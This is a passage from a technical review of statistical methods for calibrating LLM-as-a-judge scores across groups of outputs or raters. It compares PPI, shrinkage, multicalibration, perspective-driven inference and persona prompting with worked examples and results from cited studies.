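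They also tested it on summaries, answers with supporting documents, and galaxy photographs. PPI++ narrowed the intervals by about 10%, 20% and 25% respectively compared with human labels alone, and stratifying increased the reductions to as much as 20%, 30% and 35%. On the summaries, 300 labels with stratification gave about the same precision as 600 labels without a judge.

None of the strata in these real datasets was a group of people. Fisch and colleagues divided the outputs into ten bands by the judge's score to estimate the overall average more precisely. An evaluator could use groups A and B as strata, but the method would still be designed for that estimate. Each stratum's variance is multiplied by the square of its share of the outputs. Group B has a tenth of the outputs, so its variance is multiplied by a hundredth. In the example, the best allocation for estimating the overall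 average gives group B 58 of the 500 labels instead of 50.

Equally precise estimates for both groups would take about 290 labels in B and 210 in A. The standard error would then be just over 2 points in each group, but the standard error of the overall figure would rise from about 1.4 points to 1.9. An evaluator who wants good group estimates has to plan for them when allocating labels.

### Group B with its own 50 labels

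Suppose the labels are already in, and group B has 50. The evaluator can use them in four ways, and all four turn out to have the same form:

estimate = mean human label + λ × (share the judge passes among the group's other outputs − share it passes among the 50)

As before, λ = 0 uses the human labels alone and λ = 1 gives plain PPI. The best λ for PPI++ here is 0.36. Fiedler's algebra implies that Rogan-Gladen is the same formula with λ = 1/J, which is 1.82 for group B.

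Suppose the judge happens to pass 70% of the 50 labeled outputs in group B but 64% of the rest. The labeled sample is probably a little better than the group as a whole, so the estimate should come down. PPI++ lowers it by about 2 points, PPI by 6 and Rogan-Gladen by 11. The judge's verdicts in this group are only loosely related to the human ones, so most of the 6-point difference between the two pass rates is noise, and Rogan-Gladen nearly doubles it.

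The standard errors of the separate estimates come from the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues. The table compares these estimates with the shared corrections, which use all 500 labels. Typical error is the square root of (bias² + standard error²). All figures are in percentage points.

| Estimate for group B | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Rogan-Gladen | −15.8 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
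| Shared PPI | −10.8 | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| Shared curve | −6.3 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| Separate Rogan-Gladen | 0 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Separate PPI | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Separate PPI++ | 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 50 human labels, no judge | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

(These are large-sample formulas. With only about 10 bad outputs in the sample, separate Rogan-Gladen could behave worse than this, and PPI++ would have to estimate its λ from the same 50 labels.)

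Separate calibration removes the bias, but in group B two of the three versions are worse than ignoring the judge. A 95% interval from separate Rogan-Gladen would run from about 58% to beyond 100%. Plain PPI does worse than the labels alone because the judge disagrees with the human rater on 24% of group B's outputs, and these disagreements vary more than the labels do, with a variance of 0.214 against 0.160. In group A, where the judge is more accurate, plain PPI improves on the labels alone.

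PPI++ is the best of the seven, though not by much. The judge's verdicts on the rest of group B's outputs add as much precision as about 12 more human labels would. The estimated gap between the groups is still uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so the evaluator could neither confirm nor rule out a moderate difference in quality.

Fairness audits that use only labeled data are often criticized for their wide intervals, and *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) makes the same criticism for small subgroups. It also warns that an earlier method, which models the relationship between scores and labels, can give very precise but biased subgroup estimates when the model is wrong, which encourages overconfidence. Shared Rogan-Gladen has the same problem in group B, where its fairly narrow interval misses the true rate. Separate PPI++ gives an interval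 of roughly 70% to 90%, which at least shows the evaluator how uncertain an estimate from 50 labels is.

The ranking in the table depends on how much the judge's performance differs between groups. If the judge's sensitivity in group B were 0.85 instead of 0.75, the shared curve's typical error would fall to 2.8 points, against 4.7 for separate PPI++, because the curve's small remaining bias would add less error than the noise from relying on 50 labels. This trade-off is the reason to consider a compromise such as shrinkage, which moves a group's noisy estimate part of the way towards the pooled one.

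## The case for constrained pooling between groups

The term "constrained pooling" has no settled definition, and shrinkage is one of several compromises it could cover. The methods that fit the term come from drug trials, educational testing, survey statistics and computer science, where they have other names.

The general argument for constraining a correction is that a small set of labels can support only a simple one. Zhu, Xie and Rao tested this on panels of up to seven judges in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026). Their most flexible calibration made a separate estimate for every combination of verdicts, much as separate calibration does for every group. Across four benchmarks and several label budgets, simpler formulas had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. The flexible version did well on artificial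 data in which the right answer depended on six verdicts jointly, where its squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover every combination. Flexibility can therefore help, but only if the differences are real and there are enough labels to estimate them.

### Partial pooling

The most common form of shrinkage is partial pooling. Let c_pool be the shared correction and c_g the correction fitted on group g's labels alone. The group then gets

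correction for g = c_pool + w × (c_g − c_pool), where w = t² / (t² + s²)

The variance of the true corrections between groups is t², and s² is the sampling variance of c_g. A group's observed difference from the pool is partly real and partly noise, and w is the share of that difference's variance that is real. The group gets the shared correction when w = 0 and its own when w = 1.

With plain PPI, the correction is the average residual. In the running example, this is 5.2 points for the pool and, on average, 16 points for group B. With 50 labels, B's average has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If true corrections vary between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points, then w is 25 / (25 + 43) = 0.37, and B's correction is 5.2 + 0.37 × 10.8 = 9.2 points. Adding this to the judged rate of 64% gives 73.2%, between the 69.2% from shared PPI and the 80% that separate PPI gives on average.

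Group A has 450 labels and a standard error of 1.6 points, so its w is 0.90 and it mostly keeps its own correction. Group B's w would rise to 0.85 with 500 labels. The constraint therefore loosens as a group gains labels. Pooling introduces some bias in the meantime, and the evaluator also has to obtain a value for t.

### Choosing the spread

The result depends heavily on t. This table gives the result for other values of t, using the same large-sample formulas. Everything except w is in percentage points.

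| Assumed spread, t | w | Average estimate for B | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shared PPI) | 0 | 69.2 | −10.8 | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 70.1 | −9.9 | 2.4 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 73.2 | −6.8 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 76.8 | −3.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 79.0 | −1.0 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| No limit (separate PPI) | 1 | 80.0 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Five points is a poor guess for the spread. B's true correction is 10.8 points away from the pooled one, about twice the assumed spread, so the compromise does worse than separate PPI. Even a well-chosen t only reduces the typical error to 6.0 points. Shrinking separate PPI++ towards the shared curve would work better, because both of these estimates are stronger than the ones they replace. With the ideal weight, the typical error would be about 4.2 points, against 5.1 for separate PPI++, an improvement equivalent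 to roughly 20 extra labels in group B. But calculating the ideal weight requires knowing B's true correction.

When there are many groups, the evaluator can estimate t from the data by comparing how much the groups' corrections vary with how much they would vary from sampling noise alone. Two groups provide only one difference, d, and the usual estimate is t² = (d² − s_A² − s_B²) / 2, or zero if that is negative. In the example, d averages 12 points, which would give t = 7, but its standard error is 6.7 points. A sample near the top of the 95% range for d would give t = 17, while about one sample in five would give t = 0, leaving B with the shared correction unchanged.

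Statisticians who analyze drug trials have the same problem, because they often want to know whether a drug works equally well in a handful of patient subgroups. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, note that a variable with two to five subgroups usually provides too little information about the spread, so the analyst's prior assumption matters. Their example is GALLIUM, a lymphoma trial with 1,202 patients and an overall hazard ratio of 0.66, where anything below 1 favors the new treatment. Among low-risk patients, who had only 40 of the trial's 245 recorded events, the ratio was 1.17 (0.63 to 2.19), which suggests harm. Partial pooling gave 0.89, 0.78 or 0.72, depending on the assumed spread. All three favor the treatment, but a doctor might well make a different decision with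 an estimate of 0.89 than with 0.72.

### When the group really is different

Partial pooling moves the estimate for an unusual minority towards the majority's, and moves it further when the minority has fewer labels. If a judge really does treat second-language writers differently, the estimate for them will be biased towards the majority's. This is the main objection to the method, and it applies to group B, whose bias is −6.8 points when t is 5.

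Defenders reply that an unbiased estimate is often further from the truth than a biased one. James and Stein proved in 1961 that a particular shrinkage formula lowers the expected total squared error when there are at least three groups and the errors are normally distributed with equal variance. This holds whatever the true values are, even if the groups are not alike.

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, brought the idea to PPI. Their method computes a separate PPI++ estimate for each group and then takes

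estimate = w × PPI++ estimate + (1 − w) × average machine score in that group

with w = ω / (ω + s²), where s² is the sampling variance of the group's PPI++ estimate and ω is a single number for all groups. The method picks ω by minimizing an unbiased estimate of the total squared error. Li and Ignatiadis tried it on the average star ratings of 200 Amazon products, each with roughly 40 to 180 labels, and on the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups of galaxy images. Compared with PPI++ alone, it reduced the mean squared error by 20% on the products when the predictions were poor and by 48% when they were good, and by 13% on the galaxies.

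These gains are averages over the groups. On the galaxies, PPI++ alone beat the human labels in about 68% of the groups, and adding shrinkage left that share at 67%, even though the total error fell. The proof that shrinkage won't increase the average error also assumes a large number of groups. The method pulls each group's estimate towards the machine's raw average for that group, not towards the other groups. For group B that average is 64%, which is further from the truth than the estimate from the shared correction.

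Wolbers and colleagues' simulations show which subgroups pooling helps and which it harms. Each of the 1,000 simulated trials had 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. The drug worked in general but had no effect in one subgroup containing 30% of the patients. "One-way" models pool the subgroups of one variable at a time, such as age bands, while "global" models pool all 25 subgroups at once. Errors are on the log hazard ratio scale.

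| | Subgroup where the drug fails: typical error | Coverage | Worst-looking subgroup: typical error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.20 | 95% | 0.40 | 81% |
| One-way shrinkage | 0.22 to 0.28 | 82% to 93% | 0.23 to 0.27 | 91% to 93% |
| Global shrinkage | 0.28 to 0.31 | 73% to 81% | 0.24 to 0.26 | 89% to 92% |
| Overall result for everyone | 0.41 | 15% | | |

The objection is correct for the subgroup where the drug fails. Every form of shrinkage increased the error there and made a useless drug appear to cut the hazard by 9% to 21%. But an analyst doesn't know which subgroup that is and tends to look at whichever one has the worst result. In the subgroup with the worst result, the unshrunk estimate exaggerated the hazard ratio by about a third, and shrinkage removed most of the exaggeration. Shrinkage also raised the analyst's chance of picking the right subgroup from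 51% to between 63% and 67%.

Whether to shrink a group's estimate therefore depends partly on why the evaluator looked at that group. A company that scans 25 user groups and reacts to the lowest score has selected a group for its extreme result, like the analyst with the worst-looking subgroup, and should shrink that group's estimate. The case for shrinking is much weaker if the company decided in advance to check its answers to Bengali speakers, because it didn't choose them for their score.

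Partial pooling also assumes that groups are exchangeable: before seeing the data, we have no reason to expect one group to depart from the pool more than another. This assumption is false if we already suspect that judges handle some languages badly. Wolbers and colleagues leave a subgroup's difference unshrunk when there is a strong prior reason to expect one, and someone calibrating a judge can do the same.

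Intervals are a further difficulty. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) warns that shrinking the estimates can improve the aggregate error while compromising valid inference for any single task, and Li and Ignatiadis leave intervals to future work. The 2026 paper still favors borrowing. It found that, with little data, recalibrating within the task of interest was not effective and borrowing across tasks was crucial.

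### A shared shape with separate levels

An evaluator can also share one part of the correction completely and leave another part free. If f is a calibration curve fitted on all the labels, group g's calibrated score for an output with judge score S could be

f(S) + a_g

where a_g is the average of Y − f(S) over the group's own labels. The groups must agree on how much a better judge score is worth, but each has its own level, so each group's average residual on its labels is zero. This suits a judge that is uniformly harsher on one group.

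In the example, the shared curve gives 94.7% for a pass and 36.5% for a fail, so the estimate for group B is 73.7%. The group's labels have an average residual of 6.3 points, and adding that to every score raises the estimate to 80%. The standard error is about 5.3 points, nearly as low as with PPI++. Pooling helps estimate the curve's shape, but the group's level, a_g, still comes only from its own labels, so the method can't do much better than separate calibration.

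The individual scores are less accurate. A pass in group B now scores 100.9%, which is impossible, and a fail scores 42.8%. The true figures are 93.8% and 55.6%. Group B's extra errors are all good outputs that the judge failed, so the shift should have been applied only to the failed outputs. Working with log-odds would keep the scores below 100%, but it would still give the judge's verdict the same weight in both groups, when the verdict should have less weight in group B.

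Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, describes a softer version, in which both the level and the slope are partially pooled:

human score = α_r + β_r × judge score + noise, with α_r ~ N(μ_α, τ_α²) and β_r ~ N(μ_β, τ_β²)

The subscript r stands for a rubric, but it could equally stand for a group of people. Setting τ_β to zero forces a common slope, and making τ_α very large leaves the levels free. Together, these settings give the shared shape with separate levels. Morandi argues that intermediate values of τ_α and τ_β let even a new rubric with only five labels draw on the other rubrics.

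The experiments didn't test constrained pooling between groups. They used one rubric, a simulated judge and GPT-4's ratings as the reference. They do suggest that a simple correction can be learned from few labels. With 100 labels, the straight-line correction reduced an average error of 0.71 points on a five-point scale to 0.04. Its error on individual items was no lower with 1,500 labels than with 100. A neural network kept improving with more labels because the simulated judge's errors didn't lie on a straight line. In late 2026, *Quantiles, Not Points* still listed fitting a judge's calibration jointly across different tasks or rubrics as an open problem.

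### Penalizing group errors

All the methods so far require an output's group to correct its score. Examination boards often can't use them because they normally have to apply the same scoring rule to every candidate. But the relationship between an essay's machine-measured features and human marks can differ between groups of candidates.

Researchers at ETS, the organization behind the TOEFL and GRE tests, developed a method for this situation. They started from best linear prediction, which estimates a candidate's true score, meaning the score free of measurement error, from everything the test records. Haberman and Qian (2007), in *Linear Prediction of a True Score From a Direct Estimate*, showed that the best prediction is a weighted average of the direct estimate and a regression on the other information. This is partial pooling applied to one person, whose score moves towards what similar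 candidates usually get. If "similar" partly tracks demographic group, fairness becomes a problem. Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019), in *Penalized Best Linear Prediction of True Test Scores*, therefore added a quadratic penalty on subgroup biases. In outline, the scoring rule f minimizes

average of (Y − f)² + κ × Σ_g p_g × (average residual in group g)²

where p_g is a weight such as the group's share of candidates, and κ sets how much group errors count. At κ = 0 this is ordinary shared calibration. Group membership is needed to fit the rule but not to apply it.

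*Prediction of Writing True Scores in Automated Scoring of Essays* (2019), by the same three researchers, reports results for the writing sections of the TOEFL, the GRE and a test for prospective teachers. The machine features improved the prediction of true scores, and the penalty suppressed differences between groups. *Application of Best Linear Prediction and Penalized Best Linear Prediction* (Haberman, 2020) examines what ETS would have to consider before using the technique in live tests.

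The running example shows how the penalty can make individual scores less accurate when a rule has few inputs. Suppose the only input is the judge's pass or fail, so the rule is f = a + b × verdict. Without a penalty, b is 0.58 and B's average residual is 6.3 points. The two groups have different judged rates, and the only way to shrink the residual is to give the verdict less weight. Halving the residual takes a large κ, about 145, because a squared group error is much smaller than the squared errors on individual outputs. The mean squared error of the individual scores then rises from 0.096 to 0.112. As κ grows further, b approaches zero and every output's score approaches 80%.

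This happens to be right for both groups, because their true pass rates are equal. If B's true rate were 90%, a very large κ would force b below zero, and outputs that the judge failed would score higher than those it passed. A scoring rule with richer inputs, such as an essay scorer that measures dozens of features, has better options than one that uses only a verdict, because it can move weight from features that work differently across groups to features that don't.

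### Making the groups add up

Survey statisticians often have a reliable national figure and very few responses from each district. They call the problem of estimating the districts small-area estimation, and one of their tools is benchmarking, which forces the small-area estimates to agree with the reliable total. For a judge, the requirement is

Σ_g (share of outputs in g) × (estimate for g) = overall estimate

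The simplest way to make the weighted average of the group estimates match the overall estimate is to add the same amount to every group. With a spread of 5 points, partial pooling gives 80.1% for group A and 73.2% for group B on average. Weighted by 90% and 10%, these combine to 79.4%, which is 0.6 points below the overall estimate of 80%. Adding 0.6 points to both groups gives 80.7% and 73.8%.

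Group B's estimate has barely changed. Assigning the whole shortfall to B would move its estimate to 79%, but the overall estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 points with plain PPI. Because B makes up a tenth of the outputs, assigning any discrepancy entirely to B would multiply that error by ten.

Benchmarking makes published figures consistent with each other, and it protects against a model whose estimates are off in the same direction for every group. But it can't do much for a small group. All three shared corrections in the running example already add up to 80% and are still wrong for group B.

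### Multicalibration

The methods so far mostly try to get a group's average right. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, also requires the average to be right within every band of scores in each group. The groups may overlap, so one output can count as Bengali, medical and short at once. In the version that *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* uses, the condition for every group g and every band is

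| E[(Y − f) × 1(output is in g and f is in the band)] | ≤ α × τ_g

where f is the calibrated score, the indicator 1(...) equals one when its condition holds and zero otherwise, α is the tolerance, and τ_g² = E[1(output is in g) × f × (1 − f)] measures how much sampling noise to expect.

The classical way to satisfy it is a loop:

1. Start with the judge's scores.
2. Compute the average residual for every combination of group and band.
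3. Find a combination whose error exceeds the tolerance, and add its average residual to all the scores in it.
4. Repeat until no combination exceeds the tolerance.

Correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it, so the loop has to repeat. It eventually stops because each substantial correction reduces the overall squared error, which can't fall below zero.

If we run the loop on the example, starting from the shared curve, the largest error is among group B's failed outputs, which score 36.5% although 55.6% of them are good. Adding 19.1 points fixes that, and smaller corrections elsewhere bring group B to 80%. Because the two groups don't overlap, the loop ends up with the same result as separate calibration, and it has the same shortage of data. Only about 18 of B's labels fall on failed outputs, so the 19-point error has a standard error of about 12 points. A strict tolerance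 would make the loop correct for noise, and a loose one would leave B unchanged. Partial pooling would apply part of the correction, whereas this basic loop applies all of it or none.

The tolerance is also looser for small groups. The left side of the condition averages over all outputs, so a group's own error is that figure divided by the group's share of the outputs. If all scores are near 80% and fall in one band, the same α allows an error three times as large in a group with a tenth of the outputs as in a group with nine tenths. Splitting a group into more bands loosens the limit further.

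### Multicalibration on a language-model judge

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* applies multicalibration to a judge that compares two answers and outputs its confidence that the first is better. The method, CaLLM, gives a multicalibration algorithm this confidence and a numerical summary of how the two texts differ. The algorithm searches these features for patterns in the errors, so the method doesn't need a list of groups.

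The paper proves a limit on the error that can remain in a group, including one that nobody has named. In words, the group's error within a band of scores is at most

[tolerance + share of outputs in the band × (hidden error × hidden membership + visible error × proxy error)] / share of outputs in both the group and the band

"Hidden error" is the part of the judge's systematic error that the features don't reveal, and "hidden membership" is the part of group membership that the features don't reveal. "Visible error" is the error the algorithm could still detect from the features, plus an allowance for the tolerance. "Proxy error" is how far the algorithm's best stand-in for the group is from what the features reveal about membership.

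These quantities are multiplied, so the product is small if any one of them is small. If the judge penalizes dialect spellings and the features capture spelling, the method protects a group that uses those spellings even if the features can't identify its members. But the method doesn't help if the features capture neither the error nor group membership. The paper constructs cases like this in which the remaining error for a group with a tenth of the outputs can reach 50 points, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated overall.

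Naming a group means adding its membership to the features. This reduces hidden membership and proxy error to zero, leaving only the tolerance divided by the group's share. That is an improvement, but the remaining term can still be large for a rare group because its share is small.

The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets of paired answers, ranging in size from MT-Bench (709 comparisons) to the safety dataset PKU (73,900). They looked at three known biases, which concern an answer's position, its length, and whether it comes from the judge's own model family. PKU doesn't record which models wrote its answers, so they couldn't test the model-family bias there, which left 14 combinations of dataset and bias. To measure calibration error, they sorted each group's comparisons by score, added up the residuals in that order, and took the range of the running total. The figures below are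 for the worst group under each bias.

Without being given the groups, CaLLM reduced the error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family, compared with the raw judge. The best of the other methods reduced it by 36%, 22% and 31%. CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of the 14 combinations. It also raised the judge's agreement with people by an average of 4.6 percentage points, so the correction made the judge fairer between groups without making it less accurate.

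Naming the groups helped further, though unevenly. For length, it reduced the remaining error by about a third on average and by nearly half on PKU. These are the results for position:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Groups not named | Groups named |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 53,800 | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 6.9% | 4.7% |
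| MT-Bench | 709 | 13.4% | 12.5% |

The smallest dataset has by far the largest remaining error, and naming the groups reduced it by less than a tenth. The paper also reports no strong evidence of miscalibration in any of the 14 combinations once the groups were named. That includes MT-Bench, where the error was still 12.5%, so the test evidently can't detect an error of that size with 709 comparisons.

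These groups are based on the answers rather than on people. Position and length are visible in any pair of answers, and model family is known whenever the dataset records which model wrote each answer. Every comparison therefore helps to calibrate these groups, and most of them are large. Group B in the running example, by contrast, has only 50 labels, and the features might reveal very little about who belongs to it. According to the paper, its guarantees weaken for rare groups, CaLLM may fail to protect groups missing from the calibration data, and the method inherits any limitations in the human preferences used as labels.

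## The case for letting each group set its own standard

All of these methods treat the human label as correct. When the groups are raters who disagree, an evaluator who wants one label per output has to settle the disagreement before calibrating, usually by averaging or majority vote.

Suppose 20% of raters in group A and 60% in group B find a joke offensive, and nine-tenths of the raters belong to group A. By majority vote, the joke is inoffensive. The average is 24%, which is 4 points above group A's figure and 36 points below group B's. A judge that scores the joke at 24% is perfectly calibrated to this label. Another score f could divide the error differently but couldn't remove it, because f drops out when we subtract one group's average residual from the other's:

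(μ_B − f) − (μ_A − f) = μ_B − μ_A = 40 points

Here μ is the share of each group that finds the joke offensive. Calibrating the groups separately doesn't help if the evaluator has already replaced the individual ratings with the majority's verdict, since both groups then have the same label.

Checking the judge against the pooled raters can reinforce the problem. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether a judge can replace human raters, simulates a large and a small group of raters with different views. A judge that follows the large group usually passes, and one that follows the small group rarely does. The paper recommends a different version of the test for researchers who want each perspective represented.

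On questions of offensiveness, politeness or helpfulness, defenders of this position would keep each rating attached to the person who gave it and estimate a list of numbers:

θ = (θ_1, …, θ_K), where θ_g is the average rating that members of group g would give

*Whose Gold?* (2026) evaluates judges in this spirit, scoring them against each population of raters separately.

Raters disagree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of 0.24 on the safety of chatbot conversations, 0.27 on toxicity and 0.44 on politeness. Much less of the research on rater disagreement concerns helpfulness, which is what most chatbot evaluations measure.

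### Perspective-Driven Inference

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) proposes Perspective-Driven Inference (PDI), a way to estimate such a list from a few hundred human ratings. Its basic unit is a text paired with a rater whose age, gender, race and education the evaluator knows.

1. The judge scores every text.
2. The evaluator collects a first batch of human ratings from pairs chosen uniformly at random. In the experiments, this used 100 of the 200 ratings in the budget.
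3. A model learns from this batch to predict the judge's squared error, (judge score − human rating)², from the rater's demographics alone.
4. The evaluator collects another batch, choosing pairs with probability proportional to their predicted error. A small uniform component keeps every pair's probability above zero. The evaluator then refits the model and repeats this step until the budget runs out.
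5. Each rating gets a weight of 1/π, where π was its probability of being chosen. The evaluator computes a PPI++ estimate within each group from these weighted averages and resamples the data to get an interval.

The weights correct for the uneven sampling. A rating with a 40% chance of selection counts 2.5 times, and one with a 20% chance counts 5 times.

In the offensiveness test, people rated Reddit comments from 1 to 5, and GPT-5.2 was the judge. The "true" value for each age group was the average of all its ratings in a set of 1,000. "Uniform PPI" is the same estimator with all 200 ratings chosen at random. The errors are in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs.

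| | Ages 18–34 | Ages 35–49 | Ages 50+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, GPT-5.2 alone, shown a few examples | 8.0 | 10.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 |
| Error, uniform PPI | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Error, PDI | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Human ratings, uniform PPI | 87.0 | 91.4 | 21.6 | |
| Human ratings, PDI | 85.1 | 89.2 | 25.8 | |

For raters aged 50 and over, either correction is far better than the model alone, whose error exceeded 24 points with every prompt. The improvement from 5.6 to 5.2 is small, and the paper gives no interval for it. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so four extra ratings alone should produce about this much improvement.

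Error rose for the other groups as a result. The youngest raters lost only two ratings on average, but the error for their group tripled. Most of that increase presumably comes from the unequal weights, which make the same number of ratings less informative. On politeness, the error for the oldest group fell from 13.6 to 11.2 points, while the average error rose from 6.4 to 7.1.

Mehrotra and colleagues present PDI as a way to help the groups that a judge represents worst, and say it doesn't consistently beat uniform PPI overall. But an evaluator who already cares about older raters could reserve ratings for them. By the same square-root rule, giving each age group a third of the budget would reduce the oldest group's error to about 3.2 points and the average to about 3.4, better than either method in the table.

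PDI makes more sense when the evaluator doesn't know which group's ratings the judge gets wrong, though it can't help if the judge's error is the same across groups. It can also overlook a rare group. Under uniform sampling, Black raters supplied 9 of the 200 offensiveness ratings, so the first batch would contain four or five of theirs. The error model had to learn from those few whether the judge predicted Black raters' ratings badly, and PDI collected 6.8 ratings from them, fewer than uniform sampling did.

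Predicted squared error is also an imperfect guide to where ratings are needed. It is high for a group whose members disagree, as Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge. It is also high when the judge's error is constant within a group, even though a constant error takes few ratings to measure.

### Asking a judge to answer as a member of the group

A simpler approach is to put a demographic profile in the prompt and ask the judge to rate the text as that person would. Mehrotra and colleagues found this unreliable. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated offensiveness, its average error was 5.3 points with a few rated examples in the prompt and 48.4 points with a profile. With Claude Opus 4.6, adding a profile made almost no difference.

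In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested the approach on 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails, all on five-point scales. The researchers compared each model's probabilities for the five answers with the ratings each demographic group had given.

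They compared whole distributions because averages can hide disagreement. In one of their examples, four men gave a comment ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3, while four women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both averages are 2.5. The similarity score is

s = 1 − (average distance that ratings must move to turn one distribution into the other) / 4

For these men and women, ratings must move by an average of one step, so s is 0.75. A perfect match scores 1.

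When given no profile, all the base models, which are trained only to predict text, matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters. At least most of the instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, did too. The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. With the three tasks pooled, every model matched college-educated raters best. The models matched men and women almost equally well.

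Adding a profile made little difference to instruction-tuned models on average, but results improved for some groups and worsened for others. Telling a model to answer as a Black rater moved it away from Black raters' judgments, by 0.033 over all tasks and 0.074 on offensiveness. Profiles of Asian raters and women also moved it away from those groups' judgments on offensiveness, by 0.035 each. On politeness, profiles did not worsen results for any minority group. Base models improved with profiles for nearly every group on all three tasks.

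The average ratings may explain why this happens. On a 0-to-1 offensiveness scale, Black raters' scores were 0.052 above the average for all raters, but their profile raised the instruction-tuned models' scores by 0.080. Women's scores were almost exactly average, yet their profile raised the models' scores by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt triggers a stereotype about who takes offense. Even a shift in the right direction can increase the judge's error if its scores were already too high.

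### Asking for the group's average instead

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic about models, partly because they ask the model what percentage of a group would call a comment toxic, rather than asking it to play a member of the group. They then compare the model's answer with the percentage that did.

One study used 120 online comments, each labeled by about 54 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people. A single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate for women as the average of three to five women's labels. It was also more accurate than one person's guess about how a group would respond, even when that person belonged to the group.

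The reason is mostly statistical. If a share p of the group would call a comment toxic, the expected squared error of an average of k labels is

p × (1 − p) / k

while a model's is its bias² plus its variance. A model gives nearly the same answer each time, so its variance is small, and it beats the people when its bias is smaller than their sampling noise. This is a fairly low bar. For a comment that 60% of women would call toxic, the average of three labels is typically off by 28 points and the average of five by 22.

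This result concerns estimates for individual comments. A chatbot evaluation usually needs a group's average over many outputs, and the comparison is less favorable to the model for that average. If p = 0.6 for every output, the average of 50 labels on 50 different outputs is typically off by about 7 points. If a model errs in the same direction on every output, averaging does not reduce its bias, though its estimates could still serve as the judge scores in a PPI estimate.

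The advantage also weakens for some of the groups this position is meant to protect. In tests on DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, all 16 models became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latina women. Errors were also generally larger for less common groups. But narrowing the target doesn't always reduce accuracy, since several models did better on young men with little education than on young people in general.

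A model can estimate each group's figure fairly well just by recognizing comments that nearly everyone finds toxic. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether estimates followed the difference between two groups from one comment to the next, which is what separate standards are supposed to capture. For men and non-binary people, guesses by people from the group in question had a correlation of 0.31 with the true differences, compared with 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 32B and 0.07 for Qwen3 32B in its reasoning mode. For women and men, the best models did about as well as people, but even the highest correlation was only about 0.35.

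Letting a model reason before answering often made its estimates worse. For a comment that called all men trash, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and predicted that 42% of them would call it toxic, when 89% did. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that more structured reasoning helped. Its models first estimated how people in general would see a text, then considered whether a particular rater's background would shift that judgment. For models that were only prompted, adding demographics in this way reduced the squared error of group estimates from 0.263 to 0.235. The form of the question therefore seems to matter a great deal, though these studies did not directly compare the role-play and percentage prompts on the same ratings.

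### Correcting imperfect persona ratings

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* takes a middle course. It uses the judge's imitations of raters, or "persona ratings", only as a clue that human ratings can correct. Those human ratings may themselves come from the wrong mix of people, and some raters may skip disturbing texts. The estimate is

mean of m over the target sample + mean of a × (Y − m) over the source sample

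The source sample holds the human ratings, Y. The target sample has the right mix of raters and texts but no human ratings. A statistical model trained on the source sample produces m, a prediction of the human rating from the rater's characteristics, the text and the persona rating. The weight a is zero if the rater skipped the text. Otherwise, it is

a = (how common this kind of rater and text is in the target, relative to the source) / (probability that such a rater completes the rating)

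This is PPI with two changes. A fitted prediction replaces the raw judge score, and the weights make the human ratings represent the target population.

The method is "doubly robust" because its remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in m and a. If either m or a is accurate enough, that product is small and the intervals are valid in large samples. Calculating the weight a from two separately estimated quantities is unstable when the inputs include text, so the best version of the method learns a directly.

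This guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, people with the same recorded characteristics must, on average, give a text the same rating in both populations. Second, every kind of rater and text in the target must also occur in the source, with some chance of a completed rating. Third, among similar raters and texts, whether a person skips a text can't depend on the rating they would have given.

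The researchers tested the method on simulated data, helpfulness ratings of conversations from the PRISM collection, and DICES. This table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value, averaged over different levels of mismatch, skipped ratings and persona quality.

| | Simulated | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Recalibrated PPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
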